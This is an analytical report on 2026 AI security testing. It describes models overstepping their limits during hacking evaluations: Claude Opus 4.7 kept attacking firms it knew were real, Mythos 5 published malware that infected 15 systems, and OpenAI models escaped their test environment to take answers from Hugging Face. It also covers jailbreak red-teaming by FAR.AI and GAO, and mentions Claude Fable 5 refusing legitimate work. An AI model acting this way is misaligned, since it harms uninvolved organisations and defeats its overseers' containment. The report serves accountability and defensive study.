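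Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This is a fair argument for deliberately giving models limited, supervised access, but it doesn't justify leaving the connection open in a test whose instructions say there is no internet access.

Irregular's explanation for the name is also weak. It says that it normally checks invented names and that this domain wasn't widely known, but a lookup shows whether a domain is registered, however obscure it is. Irregular also notes that new domains appear all the time, which would explain the error only if somebody registered this one after the check. A safer option would be a name ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so no company can register it, though a model might notice the ending and behave differently.

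### What the models did

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run independently carried that risk, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one break-in. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so the risk was much higher in some tests than in others.

In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

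In another scenario, Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist, so it published malicious software under that name in a public library. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried several ways to get a phone number for the email sign-up before it found a provider that didn't ask for one. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new software, and Mythos used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

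Early in that run, Mythos had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In a third scenario, an unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real.

OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Gemini got into the systems of three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

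Anthropic thinks the pattern fits the idea that newer models behave better, since its newest model stopped and its oldest didn't. It rightly adds that three incidents in different scenarios are too few to be confident of this. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these attacks, so the incidents are not evidence that an ordinary customer's Claude would do the same.

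### How the Hugging Face incident differed

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the best-known OpenAI incident of that summer, and it did not involve Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that the models were in OpenAI's own test environment, ExploitGym, which gave them no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face and took the answers to the test.

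The four developers' incidents at Irregular all began with an internet connection that was already open, and the published accounts describe only basic hacking techniques. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had to defeat a barrier to reach Hugging Face. Better checks would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, but they would have helped less at OpenAI, where nobody knew the barrier had a flaw.

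Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intrusion there, but when Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had entered, it had reached two of the three by 30 July and neither had noticed anything.

News coverage sometimes mixed these events together. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* lists the Hugging Face break-in first under a heading about three incidents with "one supply chain problem". That description fits Irregular's tests, but OpenAI was running the Hugging Face test itself. The events are connected instead by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records and led to the discovery of the incidents at Irregular.

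### Who knew, and when

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified its three incidents, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and says it had notified every affected developer by the end of July.

| Developer | Organisations entered | How it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | Found the incidents itself by 24 July | 30 July |
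| OpenAI | One website reported | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One | From Irregular, late July | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | Three | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a newspaper's enquiry |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told all four developers about the issue. But Anthropic, a client of Irregular, discovered the mistake itself about three months after the first break-in in April, and told Irregular. This is consistent with Irregular's own post, in which the company says it acted after working on the problem with a customer.

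Irregular says these incidents are hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. The records of a hacking test are also full of attacks the model is supposed to make, so ordinary monitoring tools raise constant false alarms. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told *The Record* that it "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

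Irregular could have set an alarm for any traffic between outside websites and machines that were supposed to be offline. This would have been easier than spotting one suspicious attack among thousands, because the alarm would not have needed to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

### Google's defence

Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into the three companies in May. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini mistook the companies for authorised targets, caused no damage, and stopped once it determined they were real.

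Google did not tell the public sooner because it had concluded that Gemini stopped itself appropriately and showed no "model misalignment", according to McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) points out that Google had known since July. He also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Google said that, without harm to the companies, the hacks did not warrant public disclosure.

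Google can reasonably defend Gemini's behaviour, which was better than that of Opus 4.7, a model that kept attacking systems it had identified as real. Google also told the affected companies, which had the most urgent need to know, and reportedly told the US government. But Gemini stopped only after it had gained access. McKay also cautions that a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate, so it is hard to verify when Gemini identified its mistake.

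The case for silence is much weaker. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, told the *Journal* that Google seemed to be hiding behind the norms of vulnerability disclosure, "which is a very different problem". Under those norms, people who find a software flaw keep quiet while the maker repairs it, so that criminals can't exploit it first. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier. Google could also have left out the companies' names, as Anthropic did.

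Gemini's good behaviour also doesn't show whether developers can contain the models they test. Gemini stopped in May, but Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene if another model had kept going, as Opus 4.7 did.

### One testing company, four large clients

If the developers had used four testing companies with separate environments, one badly chosen name would probably have affected only one of them. Constantin argues that the incidents are better understood as one problem at one supplier than as four developers losing control of their models. This is largely right, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

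Relying on one company can also distort its test results. A scenario that is too easy will make every client's model look more capable than it is, and comparing the four scores won't reveal the error. Gray Swan has a similar position in tests of prompt injection.

Developers still have good reasons to share a tester. Few companies have the necessary skills, and developers are reluctant to give unreleased models to many outsiders. A shared scenario also makes results easier to compare. In this case, sharing also meant that OpenAI learned of Anthropic's discovery within two days of Irregular learning of it.

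A typical job for Irregular involves thousands of simulations on at least two models, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time to read the records of the simulations, and a company with only a few large clients may find it hard to ask for a longer deadline.

The developers share the blame. Meta's statement attributes the problem to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic admits that it could have checked the connection and read the records more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is better, because a developer that hands over a model with reduced safeguards is well placed to demand proof that the environment is sealed.

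### When the client controls disclosure

Irregular says it timed its August post-mortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Irregular has since confirmed that the Gemini incidents had the same cause and that it had notified the relevant developers in July. Its August statement was therefore either wrong or based on a definition of "relevant" that excluded Google. Anyone relying on it would have thought every affected developer had already commented publicly.

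Before the post came out, Irregular declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those at the three developers that had already spoken, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The post did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

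Part of Irregular's account holds up poorly when compared with Anthropic's. Irregular wrote that the problem came from a single test scenario and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had already described three incidents in three scenarios, including one in which Mythos published malicious software. As Woodward points out, incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents.

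Irregular may not have been free to name Google. Its contract with Google isn't public, but the clauses OpenAI has published would forbid a tester from revealing such findings without permission. Clauses like these protect trade secrets and unreleased products, but they also let the client decide when the public hears about a test that harmed somebody else. UK AISI had no client, and within about a week of discovering incidents in its own tests, it published how many there were and which models were involved.

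The organisations that the models broke into had not agreed to take part in any test. A contract could protect such organisations by requiring the tester to notify them directly and to publish a basic account by a fixed date, whether or not the developer is ready. The developer could still keep its model's technical details confidential.

Anthropic analyzed its incidents itself and also signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

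## Comparing models without the developers' help

Testers with ordinary accounts don't need the developer's approval to publish, and they can run the same attacks on several companies' models. Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so customers can see whether the model has improved but not whether a competitor's is safer.

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI. In the summer of 2026, the researchers attacked the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four companies have since released newer models.

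### Recombining known jailbreaks

The team began with 67 jailbreak components, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three of the components can carry a harmful request by themselves, like the bedtime story that gets recipes out of the cooking assistant. Another 21, such as personas, make the model more likely to comply. Seventeen change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first answer. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

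A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more, favouring components that tend to work. The test did not include adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's output.

Each combination can be wrapped around any harmful request. The team wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 requests per model. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped it from a subject if it failed on more than half. It tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, and then tested those that passed on all 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72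 requests (75%).

A small OpenAI model graded the answers. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the dangerous details on a prepared checklist. The team checked the grader against human judgements of 600 answers. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

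### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones against Grok and Gemini. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly exploited weak subjects that random search had already found, and had no success with Claude or GPT.

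Grok and Gemini had poor results except in biology, where no combination was universal on any of the four models. The expert's attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have fixed that subject while leaving the others about as weak as before, or weaker. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly states that an attack that worked on Grok in every subject cost $58. That was the cost of an attack that worked in at least one subject.

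The team also sent its requests without any jailbreak. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives, nuclear weapons or hacking. SpaceXAI's system blocked more than 80% of the biology requests. A filter separate from the model therefore probably explains much of why biology was different.

The grader may also explain some of this result. In biology, it missed a third of the answers that people judged successful, so a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed with the same grader, so a pass was possible, but the count for biology is probably too low.

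Anthropic's system blocked all 360 plain requests. OpenAI's system blocked almost none of those about chemical or nuclear weapons. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in either subject, so its training or its other safeguards must have prevented one. Outsiders can learn this by watching where a request stops, but unlike UK AISI, they can't ask the developer to switch off one safeguard and see what happens.

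### Cost as a measure of robustness

FAR.AI calculated the average cost of a jailbreak by dividing its total spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok at an average of $58, or about $3,650 in total, and 18 for Gemini at an average of $278, or about $5,000 in total. Most of the gap in average cost comes from Grok having 3.5 times as many jailbreaks, and the rest from Gemini costing more to test.

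The measure therefore depends partly on the developer's prices. If SpaceXAI doubled the price of Grok, the model would look twice as robust with the same safeguards. The measure isn't meaningless, because attackers do have to pay those prices. UK AISI avoids this problem by measuring the hours its experts need, though the result depends on which experts do the work.

Another weakness of an average is that it counts ten slight variations on one trick as ten discoveries. The team therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops those that fail, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The estimate also gives less weight to combinations that share many components.

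| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

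Both methods show that Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini, and that both are far cheaper than the other two models. But the methods rank the subjects differently. FAR.AI's announcement reports its lowest average cost, $24, for a cyber jailbreak of Grok, while in the second estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok was jailbroken. The $24 figure is therefore weak evidence that Grok is most vulnerable in cyber.

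Neither method includes the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their figures assume an attacker who already has the toolkit and are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

If the team finds no jailbreaks, it can't calculate an average, because it would have to divide by zero. It can only estimate a lower bound.

Suppose a share *p* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* random combinations all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the largest plausible *p* is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, *p* is at most about 0.3%, or one in 334, so an attacker picking combinations at random would have to try at least 334 on average.

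Timm and colleagues calculate that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Giving 334 combinations this full test takes about 34,400 requests, which costs about $14,200 at 41 cents per request. The team doesn't list the price it used, so the 41 cents is worked out backward from its total, assuming the calculation starts from the 1,000 random combinations.

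A careful attacker could probably spend less by first testing each combination on eight requests, since most would fail at that stage. Screening all 334 combinations this way would cost about $1,100 at the same price per request. The team takes these savings into account for Grok and Gemini, but gives the same $14,200 figure whether or not the attacker screens combinations first. It also gives the same figure for all four models, although their developers charge different prices.

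This matters for FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. If 41 cents is about right and the attacker screens first, breaking the two strongest models could cost as little as twenty times Grok's $58. That would still be a large difference, and the order of the models wouldn't change.

Even a correct lower bound describes only an average. If one combination in 334 worked, an attacker would have about a 14% chance of finding a working one in the first 50 tries.

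### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the ranking together with a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must stop every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop, though passing doesn't mean that a model is secure.

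The team recommends defences that developers have described publicly, including separate filters for requests and answers, probes of the model's internal activity, and monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of harmful help may appear in the reasoning before the final answer. The team also wants developers to test combinations of jailbreaks, because a model that resists two jailbreaks separately may fail when they are combined. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

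The strongest argument for the standard is that two large companies already appear to meet it, which suggests it is achievable. The standard's main weakness is that it sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. Timm and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Fable 5 did very well in this test, but security specialists had complained that it refused a lot of legitimate work.

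Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah is right that the ranking counts all jailbreaks equally. The team also didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Still, each of Gemini's 249 universal jailbreaks produced specific help with at least 54 of 72 dangerous requests in some subject, so they are unlikely to have all been minor. The industry rating system that Ferreira described in November might help settle such arguments, if somebody outside the industry applied it.

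SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. FAR.AI gave all the companies a chance to correct factual errors by sending them the full report before it published a version with some details removed.

### Two newer rankings

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models and is more up to date. In early December 2026 it had reports on 78 models. For chemical and biological weapons, the company gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. It keeps the test questions private so that developers don't train on them, even by accident.

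| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are three of the tracker's five newest reports. The other two are also about Gemini models, so none of the five has a result for Claude. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts at a chemical request would succeed about 13% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% with Gemini 4 Neon.

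Gray Swan counts every successful attempt, while FAR.AI counts only techniques that work on most requests in a subject. A model can occasionally give a prohibited answer without having a universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's rates don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol, on which FAR.AI found no such jailbreak.

The attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests. In the November contest, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst on the tracker overall.

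Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking on 1 December. The company, best known for comparing models' abilities and prices, combines five tests into a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything. One of the tests is based on FORTRESS, for which Scale Labs publishes separate scores for dangerous answers and needless refusals.

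The index combines the two kinds of result into one score and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. If those refusals counted twice as much as answers to harmless requests, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only 60% of the harmless ones would score about 87. A model that refused 92% of the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones would score 93. The second model would therefore rank above the first, the reverse of their order in FAR.AI's ranking.

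### Why the rankings disagree

A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. Without one, security companies can rank the same model very differently. 0DIN, which ran its jailbreak catalogue against Fable in June, lists GPT-5.4 as the easiest model to break, with 492 of 1,385 attacks succeeding. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks it fourth most secure.

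The choice of attacks is one likely reason. A catalogue contains only the attacks its contributors found, so a model may do badly simply because many of them have attacked it. The definition of success also matters. In June, 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.8, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model among its 1,500 combinations.

Longer conversations can also change how models rank. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and then with a series of messages that built on the model's replies. The success rate rose by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro in the longer conversations, but fell against three Amazon models. Single-message attacks had success rates of 2.2% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4, but in longer conversations the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. FAR.AI's attacks used one message and sometimes a fixed follow-up,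 so they would have missed weaknesses of this sort.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco switched on reasoning for one version of Grok, the success rate of attacks in longer conversations fell by 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which should have made them harder to break, so the reasoning setting can't explain their poor results.

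Testers must choose whether to run open-weight models with separate safety classifiers, and neither choice is neutral. Artificial Analysis runs these models without them, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with the classifiers in place. This comparison suits someone worried about criminals, but not a hospital that plans to add its own classifiers to an open model.

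The rankings do agree about some extreme cases. In August, F5 Labs gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 out of 100 and Grok 4.5 the lowest score on its list, 45.20. It also found that Grok had become less secure since version 4.3, and FAR.AI found the same in most subjects. But such results go out of date quickly. F5's later list ranks Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31, four places above Claude Fable 5.1.

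### Who the rankers work for

FAR.AI chose the models, designed the test and published the results itself, so it meets most of the conditions for independent testing. But it also works for developers. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reports that it raised over $30 million in 2025 and helped OpenAI test GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI's models then did very well in its ranking. Gleave used to work at Google DeepMind, according to the staff profile *Adam Gleave*, and Google's model did badly. Neither connection is evidence of bias, and F5 got similar results for the best and worst models, which makes serious bias less likely.

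Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it ranks. Several of them sponsored its 2025 contest, and it helped Anthropic test Fable 5. It publishes an independence policy with the tracker and says it publishes every result. That promise matters because a company with these clients would face the most pressure to withhold results that embarrass them. The tracker also includes results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be ranking a product that carries its own name.

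Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models. Industry partners also helped decide which harms to test first. Artificial Analysis had also tested Fable 5 before its release, which requires a developer's cooperation. These arrangements give developers some influence over what the index measures, but don't let them change a score. Gray Swan is also a partner, so its ranking and Artificial Analysis's aren't entirely independent.

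### What an ordinary account can't show

FAR.AI deliberately made its test easier than it could have been, as Gleave explains in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost too much to run on this scale but are the most likely to work on well-defended models. UK AISI used adaptive attacks, with much better access and pre-release versions, to find universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6. This is a good reason not to take FAR.AI's zero to mean that no jailbreak exists. Claude and ChatGPT also failed when US government auditors tested them covertly that spring, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

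The test could also make some models look weaker than they are, because it leaves out the risk that an attacker gets caught. The first round alone required 60,000 harmful requests per model. A developer that noticed an ordinary customer sending that many could close the account, and the attacker would have to start again under another name.

Timm and colleagues don't report whether any company blocked their accounts or had agreed to leave them open. If SpaceXAI and Google failed to notice the testing, their monitoring is as weak as their other safeguards. But they may have recognised FAR.AI and let it continue, in which case a stranger would find it harder to get a jailbreak for $58.

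## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, attacked four AI products without telling the companies that made them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes the tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority-party member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had requested the study.

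GAO chose the products and scenarios, did the work with public money and published the results itself. The companies only gave interviews and wrote comments, which GAO printed. The study therefore meets all four conditions for independent testing, which hardly any other case does. The trade-off for this independence was poor access, since GAO's investigators had only what any customer could get.

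### How the tests worked

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms in the United States as of April 2026. It consulted experts to choose two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario so that investigators couldn't give a product the subject they expected it to handle worst.

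GAO also labeled the platforms A to D at random and didn't publish which was which, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies. Even someone who could match the letters to the platforms would learn little about which company was safer, because each platform faced only one scenario.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post by a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, gives the fullest account of the method outside the report. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. They planned to stop once a platform had given them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

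The investigators first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, academic studies and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, adjusting each message to the platform's last answer, and got past the safeguards on all four.

If GAO had stopped after the prewritten prompts, it would have reported that every product passed. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, but they used automated search and a lot of computing power. GAO's investigators needed only a chat window and what the agency calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO sensibly didn't publish the techniques or the prompts, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

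### What the platforms produced

Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. All four suggested a method and specific targets. Both explosives plans also included an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season.

Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing requests, removing text or suspending an account. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the undercover account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused those deletions.

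A suspension at that stage can't take back the information, but it may still be useful. A real attacker would need time to gather materials, so a company that notices a worrying conversation a day late could still alert the police. GAO ended its test once it had the plans, so the test doesn't show whether any company would have alerted the police.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the safeguards had "failed". The written report says only that the prompts triggered the safeguards and that the investigators got around them. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 accounts, found that they differed over whether to put Walsh's word or the report's description first. Walsh's word is fair if the purpose of a safeguard is to keep a dangerous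 plan from the user. The report's wording is more useful to an engineer because it locates the fault. The platforms recognised the early requests as dangerous but didn't apply the same caution to the rest of the conversation.

### How GAO checked the plans

To check the models' answers, GAO's investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also looked into whether the suggested materials were on sale and whether buying them would have to be reported to the authorities, and they visited some of the suggested locations. Most jailbreak studies instead use an AI judge to compare answers with a checklist.

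The investigators found mistakes in the plans. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place and another had overlooked high walls that would block the view of the targets. Errors like these could spoil an attack, but a person who visited the site, as the investigators did, could notice and correct them.

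GAO called a plan viable if someone "would likely be able to carry out plans" made with the information. That standard doesn't require the attack to succeed, which would also depend on factors such as the weather and the police. The investigators built nothing, and GAO acknowledges that safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step. It had to rely on expert judgement for the hardest question, whether a person with no training could make a working device.

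Detailed instructions don't guarantee success. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) says an AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. It also reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. A shooting requires far less technical skill than building a missile, so AI's help with planning may matter most where the attacker already has the means.

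### The companies' replies

None of the four companies is reported to have denied that its safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It wrote that it took the finding seriously and that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI said that it worked to improve safety with each release.

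Anthropic's complaint about verification is reasonable as it applies to outside readers, because the public report omits model details and the specific results. It is less clear why Anthropic itself couldn't check the findings, since ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request, and OpenAI was able to review its own model's answers.

OpenAI's review is the most informative of the replies. According to Brinsa, the company examined 325 ChatGPT responses and concluded that three, or 0.9% of responses, fell short of its current policy. But GAO counted ChatGPT among the platforms that had provided a viable plan, and since there was only one task, the failure rate per task was 100%.

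These figures have two possible explanations. The three bad responses may have contained everything that mattered, so a failure rate below 1% was still enough for an attacker who could keep asking. Alternatively, much of the plan may have come from responses that OpenAI considers acceptable. Tourists have harmless reasons to ask about public events in a city, and a model can't refuse everyone who asks. The danger would then come from combining the answers, and a safeguard that judges each answer separately would miss it, however accurate it was. The fix depends on which explanation is right, because more refusal training might prevent three bad answers but wouldn't help much with hundreds of acceptable ones.

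Attackers also control much of the evidence of intent that a safeguard relies on. In an earlier brief on malicious use, GAO noted that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones, and that NIST and others had found that no AI system can be fully secured. A chemist, a novelist and a bomber may all give the same explanation for a question. A company can check who its customers are, as Anthropic does before giving anyone access to Mythos, but that would be difficult for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

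### How much four tests can prove

The Stochastic Parrot notes that GAO warned that its sample was not statistically significant. Still, all four tests succeeded. If the tests were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 47% would produce four successes in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.47^4 is about 0.05. The result is therefore unlikely if the true rate is much below one half. For any single platform, though, one success in one test is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%.

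The tests weren't fully independent of one another, since an investigator who has broken one chatbot has probably learned something useful about the next. The small number of tests is a bigger problem for comparing platforms than for GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to prove that a determined customer can get past a product's safeguards.

The case is weaker on how much the AI contributed. In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO says that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured how long the job took with AI, but nothing in its published summary suggests that it measured how long the job would take without AI, since it had no comparison group.

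A fairer test of that claim would recruit people with no relevant expertise and randomly assign them to use either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Both groups would get the same task and 12-hour limit, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Much worse plans from the search-engine group would strongly support GAO's concern about AI filling gaps in people's knowledge, while plans nearly as good would mean the chatbots had given an attacker little extra help.

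GAO's claim is plausible even without that experiment, because collecting scattered facts and fitting them to a particular place and date is slow work that chatbots do well. But the investigators' results may not show how an amateur would do. Although they posed as people with limited knowledge of AI, they had read the research on jailbreaks and knew to continue after the first refusals. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

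The agency also concluded that misuse of AI is a "growing" risk, but a single round of tests can't establish a trend. GAO could check whether the risk is growing by repeating the same tests every year with new models.

### Old models, current products

Google correctly objects that the models have changed. GAO worked on the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and released the results about half a year after the tests. ABC News dates the random assignment to April, about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so GAO almost certainly tested an older Claude model with weaker safeguards. All four companies say they have since improved their models or safeguards.

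Brinsa answers that "promises are not reruns". New models don't automatically fix the problem either, as FAR.AI still found cheap universal jailbreaks for explosives on Gemini and Grok that summer. GAO's results no longer measure any current product, but they remain good evidence about the products available to the public in April.

GAO's investigators tested the product as sold, including any monitoring and account bans. Because the tests were covert, the companies could not prepare a special version, watch the accounts more closely or repair a weakness just beforehand. A test arranged with a developer cannot provide quite the same evidence. Switching off safeguards and account bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI, helps testers find more flaws, but the system they attack is then different from the one customers use.

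Covert testing also avoids the configuration errors that can occur when a developer sends a tester a special copy, as happened to UK AISI with GPT-5.5. Its main disadvantage is that testers learn little about causes. GAO could see that a platform had refused and later complied, but not whether a classifier had missed the later request or had never checked it.

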